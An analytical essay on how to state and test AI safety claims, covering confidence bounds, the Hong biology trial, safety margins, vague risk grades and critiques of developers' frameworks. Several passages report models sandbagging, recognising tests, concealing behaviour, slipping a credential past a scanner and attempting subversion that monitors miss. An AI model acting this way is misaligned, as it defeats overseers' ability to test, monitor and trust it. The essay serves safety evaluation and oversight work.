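Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two independent parts fail in the same hour. If each part fails at most once in about 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour at most about once in a billion hours. Testing each part on a bench for roughly 95,000 hours without a failure would support the figure for that part. Engineers must still analyse the design to show that the parts are independent, for example that one batch of bad fuel couldn't stop both. Feakins and colleagues mention tests of how propellers withstand bird strikes as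 one step in an argument of this kind.

Self-driving cars are the best-known case in which people hoped to rely on testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table gives the distances at 95 per cent confidence and the time 100 cars would need to cover them, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

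| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| A rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

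The first figure comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. At 50 per cent confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough. A smaller improvement is much harder to show, and if the cars were only 5 per cent safer than people, it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety by test-driving alone before selling them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many were on the road.

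Ten years later, one company has driven distances on this scale. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes instead of 50, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The distance is still short of the 275 million miles needed for a claim about deaths alone, even with a perfect record. Quartz (2026) reports further reservations: severe crashes are few, the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and much of the data comes from Waymo itself. Waymo also gathered this evidence while running a taxi service, after the decision that Kalra and Paddock wanted evidence to inform.

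### Where the rule breaks down for AI

A company can run 3,000 sessions with a coding assistant in an afternoon. Making sure that the trials meet the rule's assumptions is harder than collecting enough of them.

The rule assumes that every failure is detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a trial found no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the company's checking software detects only 60 per cent of deletions, 3,000 sessions with no recorded deletions support a limit of one in 600.

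The trials also have to be independent. The company might reach 3,000 by running 100 tasks 30 times each. If the assistant always does the same thing on the same task, these amount to 100 trials, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Statisticians have a rough correction for cases in between. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the effective number of trials is

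*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 194 trials and support a limit of only one in 65.

Real use may include things that the tests left out. Suppose a share *u* of real sessions is of a kind that the company never tested. For all the tests show, the assistant might fail in every one of those sessions, so the most the company can claim is

overall failure rate ≤ (1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*.

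If *u* is 1 per cent, 3,000 clean trials support an overall limit of 1.1 per cent, and a million would lower it only to 1 per cent. To claim a lower limit, the company has to argue that the untested sessions resemble the tested ones.

The name of a test can make this step easy to miss. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, described the MASK benchmark as a way to "evaluate honesty". Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that the benchmark tests for dishonesty in one dataset. Passing it is some evidence that a model is honest elsewhere, but does not guarantee it.

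Adversaries cause a worse mismatch, because they choose their inputs. If one prompt in a million makes the assistant write malware, a test of 3,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. A criminal whose script tries 1,000 random prompts an hour would find one in about 1,000 hours on average, and a skilled criminal might need far less time. Either could then reuse and share the prompt. Collman and colleagues write that a defence covering 99 per cent of the possible attacks may succeed only 1 per cent of the time against an opponent who searches for the gap. Against such opponents, the number of hours an expert team needs to break in is more informative than the share of random prompts that get through.

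Finally, a model may be able to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose the assistant recognises 90 per cent of the test sessions and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 of the 3,000 sessions then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the bound rises to one in 100. If it recognises all of them, the company has learned nothing about how the assistant behaves when it does not detect a test.

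Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They add that researchers who found a worrying behaviour have sometimes also found the model trying to conceal it, so tests may be able to detect such an ability for only a short period. More tests of the same kind won't help much if nobody knows what share of them the model recognises as tests. The company would need other evidence, such as records of real use.

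### "Not shown to be dangerous" and "cannot rule out"

Suppose the evidence puts a risk between *a* and *b* at a stated confidence level, and the limit is *L*. Four statements are then easy to confuse.

| Statement | True when |
|---|---|
| We have shown that the risk is below the limit | *b* is below *L* |
| We have shown that the risk is above the limit | *a* is above *L* |
| We have not shown that the risk is above the limit | *a* is not above *L* |
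| We cannot rule out that the risk is above the limit | *b* is not below *L* |

After 300 clean sessions, the assistant's failure rate lies between zero and one in 100, a range that includes the limit of one in 1,000. The company has therefore neither shown that the assistant exceeds the limit nor ruled it out. The same would be true if it had run no tests, so the decision about release depends on whether the company or its critics bear the burden of proof.

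"Cannot rule out" also needs a confidence level. Nobody can rule out anything with complete certainty, so the phrase, taken literally, applies to every model, even the weakest. Collman and colleagues raise this about Google DeepMind's framework and say the company could easily clarify the point if it has a specific confidence level in mind.

If a model breaks into a well-defended system once, it has shown that it can, but a model that fails a hundred times may still have the ability. Collman and colleagues therefore treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and complain that several developers treat them as an upper bound.

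In August 2026, OpenAI said of preliminary tests of its model Astra that "we cannot rule out the critical capability level at this time", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, so at that point it had not shown whether the model was above or below the threshold. It still paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and limits on network access. On 1 September it announced that Astra had met the threshold.

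OpenAI thus applied two standards of proof. It took precautions on the strength of a doubt, but waited for more evidence before it gave the model the label. This makes sense if a needless precaution costs much less than a missing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict controls on a model that doesn't need them waste £10 million, and that lax controls on a model that has reached Critical cause £990 million of damage. If *q* is the probability that the model has reached Critical, strict controls are worthwhile when

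£990 million × *q* > £10 million × (1 − *q*),

which is true whenever *q* is above 1 per cent. A company with these costs could say "we put the chance above 1 per cent" instead of "we cannot rule it out". The statement that Help Net Security quotes contains no probability, so readers in August could not tell whether OpenAI considered the Critical level a remote possibility or the likely result.

### A trial with 153 novices

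*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large experiments on how much AI helps people with a dangerous skill. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no instructions beyond the goals.

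Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 77 people in the first group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The 76 in the second group could use the internet but no AI tools. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

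The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

This result can fairly be summarised as "no significant difference" but not as "no difference". Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but there were so few successes that they estimate the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

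After seeing the low completion rates, they therefore designed an analysis that combined the data from all five tasks. It suggests that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The first interval happens to have the same upper end, but it concerns the whole core sequence rather than a single task. This result supports some claims about novices with mid-2025 models but not others.

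| Claim about a typical task | What the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 permits |
|---|---|
| "AI makes no difference" | Possible, but so is a doubling |
| "AI helps" | Probable (the analysis gives 85.5 per cent), but not shown at the 95 per cent level |
| "AI no more than doubles the success rate" | Not shown, because 2 is inside the interval |
| "AI no more than triples the success rate" | Supported, because 3 is outside it |

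If a regulator's limit were a threefold increase, these models would pass on this measure. If it were a twofold increase, this trial could not show whether they passed. Other results lean towards some benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. Growing cells was the easiest of the core tasks, and 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and the AI users' confidence in the models declined over the weeks.

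The trial doesn't support claims about experts, because novices may miss a wrong answer that an expert would correct. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. A developer could reasonably apply the upper bound to a model weaker than those in the trial, but not to a stronger one, such as the leading models of late 2026.

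### Safety margins

A safety margin is a gap left between a measured level and the limit to cover error. Suppose the company has set its capability threshold for hacking at a score of 60 per cent on the practice networks. Chance variation in the tests could make the score 5 points too low. Users might add another 10 points with better tools than the testers had. The score also rises by 3 points a month as training continues, and the company tests every four months, so it could rise by 12 points between tests. To cover all three, the company needs a margin of 27 points and should act once the assistant scores 33 per cent. If it tested every month, it would need a margin of only 18 points and could wait until the score reached 42 per cent.

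Some frameworks try to catch dangerous abilities that could develop between rounds of tests. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 includes an "alert threshold" to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever a model's effective computing power had more than doubled. Collman and colleagues argue that nobody knows how often to test, because an ability might appear after effective computing power increases by only 50 per cent.

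A margin protects against errors of roughly the expected size and kind. Collman and colleagues point to older pressure vessels and bridges, which engineers made thicker or gave extra supports because they couldn't calculate loads precisely. These structures could still fail in unforeseen ways, such as by brittle fracture. Likewise, a margin of 27 points on the practice networks doesn't protect against a dangerous ability that the networks don't test.

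A company can also easily choose a margin that is far too small. In the earlier calculation of costly attacks, the limit was one a year, and the two analysts estimated 0.05 and 6. If the company demanded a tenfold margin, the lower estimate would still pass, even though the other was six times the limit.

### When "very low" has no number

Developers, including Anthropic in its system cards, often grade risks with phrases such as "very low". Suppose one reader takes this to mean that each model has a one in 100 chance of causing a disaster each year, and another takes it to mean one in a million. If 20 such models stay in use for five years, the first reader should expect about one disaster, and the second should expect about a one in 10,000 chance of one. Both readers can accept the developer's grade but reach different conclusions about whether anyone should use the models.

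Nobody can add verbal grades of risk together. Six risks of one in a thousand total about six in a thousand, but the total of six "very low" risks might be very low or worrying. A developer who graded a risk "very low" can also defend that grade after a disaster by saying that unlikely things sometimes happen.

The phrase can also conceal how sure the speaker is. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that her argument is sound, in which case the risk is one in a million. If it is unsound, she thinks the risk is one in 100. Her overall estimate is

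0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong. She might honestly write "very low" while thinking of the one in a million. Strengthening the argument to get from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change the total. Checking whether it is sound could change it a great deal.

A developer can fix much of this by defining its terms numerically, for example "very low" as a chance below one in 10,000 per year. A range can also express uncertainty, which addresses the usual objection that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence allows. For example, "between one in a million and one in a thousand" is imprecise, but it still rules out one in 20.

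### Whether safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues, writing for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole, make a similar complaint about entire safety frameworks. They examined versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025.

Collman and colleagues accuse the companies of writing as though a test result were a fact about the model. For example, Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, and Collman and colleagues insert "we assess to" before "pose". The difference matters because a dangerous model that passes its tests would not get the safeguards. They find that none of the frameworks adequately allows for such misses, specifies how much residual risk the company would accept, or describes a process for estimating probabilities.

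They want each company to publish its estimates of the total risk, how reliable its safeguards are and how often its tests miss a dangerous ability, as well as how much residual risk it will accept, with reasons for each. The estimates can be guesses, such as "We estimate a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated". They argue that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

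A defender can reply that leaving out a probability is not the same as claiming a low one. A framework sets out what to do if a test gives a certain result, and people can follow it without knowing how likely each result is. Collman and colleagues answer that a company which ignores a risk is assuming that the risk is small enough to ignore. That doesn't always follow, since a company may leave out a risk because it doesn't know what to do about it. Anthropic gave this reason for omitting highly persuasive AI from its commitments. But in the same document, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk, and it is hard to see how it could make that case about an ability it did not yet understand.

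Another reply is that the numbers would be little better than guesses, and that publishing them would suggest unreasonable confidence. Collman and colleagues accept that people would call the numbers wrong. They say this is partly the point, because critics can't correct an estimate they have never seen. They note that NASA frequently publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt. The worry about false precision is a weak reason to publish nothing, because publishing wide ranges would address it.

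The best reply is probably that a developer can allow for its ignorance without measuring it. It can leave a safety margin, or tighten its controls as soon as it can't rule out a danger, as OpenAI did with Astra more than a year after the latest of these frameworks. Collman and colleagues themselves praise Anthropic for requiring a positive argument that a model is well short of a threshold. Still, without an estimate of how often tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody can tell whether such precautions are enough.

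Collman and colleagues' broader view is that creating superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. They say that readers needn't share this view to see the gaps in the frameworks, and the gaps don't establish it.

Developers could measure at least part of what Collman and colleagues ask for. A company could train 20 models to hide a harmless skill and give them to testers who don't know what to look for. If the testers found the skill in all 20, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the testers miss at most about 14 per cent of skills hidden this way.

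## What published safety claims state and what they leave out

A reader can compare any published claim with the eight parts of a complete safety claim. The table below does this for three claims from 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, explains when the company will accept the risk from a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, grades the risks from that model. In November, OpenAI agreed to let an outside organisation, Apollo Research, assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models secretly work against the company. (For Opus 5.5, the table covers the card's executive summary and the definitions of the thresholds it refers to.)

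| Part | OpenAI's framework | Opus 5.5 | The claims Apollo will assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, system | Stated: models covered by Californian and EU law | Stated: Claude Opus 5.5 | Implied: "models", some of them unreleased |
| *D*, deployment | Stated: release, and some internal use | Stated: release with extra biological safeguards | Stated: training, testing and internal use |
| *t*, period | Implied: until something material changes | Missing | Implied: up to the date of the assessment |
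| *H*, harm | Stated: for example, more than 50 deaths in one incident | Implied: "catastrophic harm" | Missing |
| *T*, threat model | Stated for weapons and hacking, provisional for loss of control | Stated for weapons and misalignment | Stated: a model covertly works against its developer |
| *L*, threshold | Implied: "acceptable levels" | Implied: "low" risk | Implied: no attempts at all |
| *B*, baseline | Stated for one tier: the tools of 2021 | Implied for novel weapons | Not needed, because the claims are absolute |
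| *c*, confidence | Missing | Missing | Missing |

All three leave out the confidence level, and none gives a probability of harm that the developer would accept.

### OpenAI's "acceptable levels"

OpenAI wrote its framework to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The framework's main rule is that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds enough safeguards. By releasing a model under the framework, OpenAI therefore implies that the model's risk is acceptable.

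The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation (such as election interference) and loss of control. The risk must be of severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. California's law also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's figure leaves out, though the word "including" leaves room for other severe harms.

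OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. The upper two tiers are roughly as follows.

| Danger | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Enables a novice to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human help |
| Hacking | Removes the bottlenecks that stop small organisations from scaling up attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal |
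| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably tell whether it is evading control |
| Manipulation | No tier yet | No tier yet |

A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", but the definition doesn't specify how much money or time the novice has. A "small organization" could be five friends or a criminal firm with 200 staff. The tiers for loss of control are exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. OpenAI thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

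Only the tier for novices and known weapons has a baseline with a fixed date, the tools available in 2021. The lowest tier for hacking compares the model with "publicly available resources", which change over time and now include other AI models.

OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, but it doesn't say how high a probability it would accept. Suppose its analysts concluded that a new model, with its safeguards, had a 1 in 200 chance each year of contributing to an attack that killed more than 50 people. OpenAI's framework doesn't determine whether the company should release that model, so it could approve one such model and reject the next without breaking its own rules.

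OpenAI's framework deals with uncertainty better than the ones Collman and colleagues criticised. OpenAI treats a one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people could get the model to do. It also says it has assumed that a model had crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But it doesn't say how sure it has to be before ruling this out.

OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. At least every six months, it decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, although people may keep using the old one.

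### Anthropic's "low" and "very low"

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities. Its July card for the earlier Opus 5 defines both terms, which concern chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. A CB-2 model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of such weapon.

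These are fairly complete threat models, with an actor, a route and a harm, but "significantly help" is not quantified. Novices in Hong and colleagues' trial did an estimated 1.4 times as well on a typical task with AI as without it, and it is unclear from the definition whether that would count as significant help.

Anthropic's statement that a model has CB-1 capabilities is partly a precaution. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that it conservatively treats its models as if they do. It then adds safeguards and judges the remaining risk "low but still not negligible". A reader who sees only "CB-1 reached" might think the risk is higher than Anthropic does.

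For CB-2, Anthropic relies largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model in tests and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", so at least some of that uncertainty also applies to the claim about Opus 5.5.

Some weaknesses may also matter less to the actor in the threat model than they do in a test. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 in biology partly because it wasted time checking its own work. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 5* that no smart user would let a model idle for eight hours during a $10,000 experiment. The CB-2 threat model is about a well-resourced team, which would presumably notice and correct the problem. This argument matters less for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic gave that model the stronger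 biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5.

The only numerical test in the summary's paragraph on catastrophic risks is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI development. Anthropic says its internal measures do not show one. The cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also report that the model tried to get round a safety classifier or another restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. If Anthropic monitored 50 million completions a week (an invented figure), that could still be almost 5,000 attempts a week. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task, so this rate is little help in estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

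Anthropic grades the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in words. In July it rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low", though higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. On 1 September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised the grade to "low", saying that recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain. Three weeks later it kept the grade at "low" for Opus 5.5, even though *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the model had the best scores so far on the company's main alignment test.

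Scores can improve while the grade gets worse, because the grade also depends on how far Anthropic trusts its tests. But the new grade doesn't show what changed. Anthropic might have raised its best estimate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which would be a reason to add safeguards. Or it might have kept the estimate and widened the range around it, which might be a reason to improve the tests.

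Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its overall judgment into eight claims. One is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which is the kind of explicit claim about completeness that Goemans and colleagues asked for. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered is "very unlikely". The report gives four arguments for this claim. Two lead to the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two to the conclusion that it is "somewhat unlikely".

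The strength of the combined conclusion depends on whether the arguments are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds, the two "unlikely" arguments each cut the odds by a factor of four, and the two "somewhat unlikely" arguments each cut them by a factor of two. If all four are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 64 and the probability is about 1.5 per cent. If they all share one weakness, together they may lower the odds little more than the best single argument would, leaving the probability close to 20 per cent. One possible shared weakness, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

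The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. It is therefore a second opinion on Anthropic's argument, not an independent test of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed.

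### Four claims about subversion

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcement, OpenAI says that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use and complement its own safety cases. Apollo will assess these four claims:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
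3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

If all four were true, they would make a reasonable argument that a model is not secretly working against OpenAI. The model would have had no incentive to learn to do so, and would not have done so under pressure or in ordinary work. If it tried in future, someone could find out.

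Events that OpenAI has already reported could make the third claim false, depending on what counts as subversion and as "internal use". The model that disguised a credential to get it past a scanner was certainly trying to get around a safeguard, but it told the user, so it was hardly covert. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, which may or may not count as "internal use".

The third claim also implies a threshold of zero, since a single attempt would refute it. Evidence from monitoring supports a claim of "few attempts" much better than a claim of "none". Suppose monitoring has an 80 per cent chance of catching each attempt. If a model made ten independent attempts, the chance of missing them all would be about one in ten million, but if it made only one, the chance would be one in five. And if the same trick defeated the monitoring every time, even ten attempts could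 go unnoticed.

"Detectable" is a weaker claim than "detected", because a researcher who reads a transcript three weeks later may find reasoning that an automatic monitor missed, but the model could already have done damage by then. "Strong" evaluations also need a definition, because a test that elicits no subversion could have been too easy.

None of the four claims specifies a harm. A model could satisfy them all and still wipe a customer's files by mistake or help a criminal on request. Leaving harms out sensibly limits what Apollo has to assess, but a favourable result is not a claim that the model is safe in general.

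Apollo might supply some of the missing parts. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each report is to state its limitations and any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce, another assessor, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests and will see some of the documents behind its safety cases. Transluce won't be able to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

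### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, looked for the same kinds of gap in the frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 per cent if it didn't mention the subject to 100 per cent if it covered the subject as well as possible. One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed it. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues' risk management framework, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

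Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. These scores measure how much a framework contains and how firmly it commits the company, not how safe the company's models are.

Scores were especially low for what Stelling and colleagues call risk tolerance, the greatest risk that a company will accept. Every company scored below 25 per cent. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm".

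A few companies put numbers on severity. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company attached a probability. OpenAI's newer framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, so the company now has two definitions of severe harm whose dollar thresholds differ by a factor of at least 100. OpenAI says that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. If it claims that a model poses no unacceptable risk of "severe harm", readers need to know which document it is using.

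None of the twelve companies scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable limits on the safeguards of deployed models. Stelling and colleagues give an example of such a limit, a rule that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to bypass the safeguards may succeed. Eight companies also scored 10 per cent or less for numerical capability thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". One exception was OpenAI's threshold for AI that sustains a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

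Stelling and colleagues scored only the published frameworks, so a company with good internal rules but a short public document would score badly, and one that ignores its own promises could score well. They also judged whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well on capability thresholds that were far too high. Some of them had helped write the framework behind the criteria, and their organisation, SaferAI, contributed to G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored, and the scores predate OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

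Still, the main finding about thresholds doesn't depend much on how harshly someone scores. Stelling and colleagues quote the passages behind each score, so a company could refute the finding by pointing to a probability of severe harm in its framework that they missed.

### Changes that announcements leave out

A claim that a model is below a threshold also depends on which version of the threshold the developer used. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and checked whether a reader could learn what had changed from the developers' own announcements. He divided twelve pairs of versions, from seven developers, into 710 commitments. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, who had to act, or what they had to disclose.

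xAI published no account of its revisions. The other developers made 392 material changes across eight pairs of versions.

| What the developer's account tells a reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which commitment or class of commitments changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Which commitment or class changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's strict definition of "silent" covers the last two rows, which total 64 per cent, and his lenient definition covers only the last row. The strict figure depends partly on how finely the documents are divided. It fell to 49 per cent when Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments.

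Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict definition, 70 per cent of these changes were silent, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to wording that refers only to "historical rates". Its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Under the old wording, a model that doubled the pace of 2020–2024 would have reached the threshold. Under the new wording, the company could argue that doubling isn't substantial, or compare the pace with that of different years. It could therefore truthfully claim that a model has not reached the threshold, even if the same model would have reached it under the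 old wording.

A developer that explains why it changed its framework may not list everything it changed. Stelling and colleagues praise Anthropic for the extensive reasoning it published with its 2026 policy. Zhu found that the account of that revision omitted 58 of 86 material changes on the strict definition and 27 on the lenient one. For instance, it omitted that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies for most of its revisions, but not for this one, its largest. For one revision that did have a marked-up copy, Zhu found that the copy showed all five material changes, while the accompanying prose omitted two.

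OpenAI promises to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of a material update to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Zhu's results suggest that the changelog's value will depend on how detailed it is. OpenAI listed twelve changes when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, but Zhu counted 42 material ones.

The study's greatest weakness is that no other person checked the coding. AI models from Anthropic, one of the developers in the study, helped with the first pass and did the reliability checks. Two further Claude models agreed well with Zhu about which changes were material, but less well about whether an announcement had fully identified them. On a sample of the changes, they would have put the strict rate at 52 or 55 per cent instead of 58, so the disagreement doesn't change the overall finding. Zhu also didn't compare AI with other industries, and he stresses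 that a silent change is not evidence that a developer meant to hide it.

### The case for discretionary wording

Much of the vagueness comes from words such as "may" and "appropriate". OpenAI, for example, promises "appropriate" safety margins and mitigations. Stelling and colleagues scored such discretionary wording lower than firm commitments. Mowshowitz says flexibility is the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's 2026 policy, which he calls "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

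Developers have a reasonable defence for using judgment instead of a fixed test score. OpenAI says that its automated tests measure only proxies for risk, and that better ways of drawing out a model's abilities may appear after testing. It therefore weighs the results alongside expert opinion and other evidence in a "holistic judgment". A rule that tied release to one test score could force the company to approve a model that its experts distrusted. Discretion can also make a company more careful, as it did when OpenAI treated models as having crossed a threshold even though it had no direct evidence that they had.

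Firm wording also increases a developer's legal risk. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. Developers can reduce that risk by promising less, so the law may discourage the specific promises that would make a framework useful to outsiders.

Uncertainty about risk doesn't justify leaving out the year of a baseline, the period a claim covers or the assumed attacker's budget, because a developer can specify all three without a forecast. OpenAI chose 2021 as the baseline year for one tier and could choose a year for the others. Developers have a stronger case for discretion over the acceptable probability of harm. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 75 per cent on governance but less than a third on risk analysis.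 They suggest that good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet.

Developers already have some of the numbers for safeguards. Anthropic counted how many hacking attempts Fable 5's safeguards flagged in a test, and it could have announced beforehand how many they had to flag. A fixed target might tempt a developer to choose an easy test, but that is a better reason to specify the test as well than to have no target.

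Discretion also lets companies correct promises that turn out to be mistaken. This could explain why most revisions weaken commitments, if the first versions were too ambitious. It explains less well why announcements mention the weakened commitments less often, since a company that has learned something has good reason to explain it. Zhu suggests that the people who write the announcements may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

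Promises from companies outside the frontier are only limited evidence of what frontier developers could promise. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier. Those companies may have found better practices, or they may find strict promises easy to make because their models are unlikely to reach the thresholds soon.

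A developer could be specific and keep some discretion. It might write, "We will not release a model if expert testers bypass its safeguards within 100 hours, unless our board publishes its reasons for releasing it." The board could still approve the release if it thought the test was misleading, but outsiders would know it had made an exception.

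## Whether "safe" has a definite meaning without these parameters

Vague wording may be defensible, but a critic could object to more than vagueness. If someone calls a system safe and adds nothing, the critic might say, there is no definite claim to agree or disagree with. The argument runs as follows:

1. The verdict on one unchanged system can change with the threat model, the baseline or the threshold.
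2. An unqualified "it is safe" supplies none of these.
3. If the truth of a statement depends on values that nobody has supplied, the statement has no definite content.
4. So an unqualified "it is safe" has no definite content.

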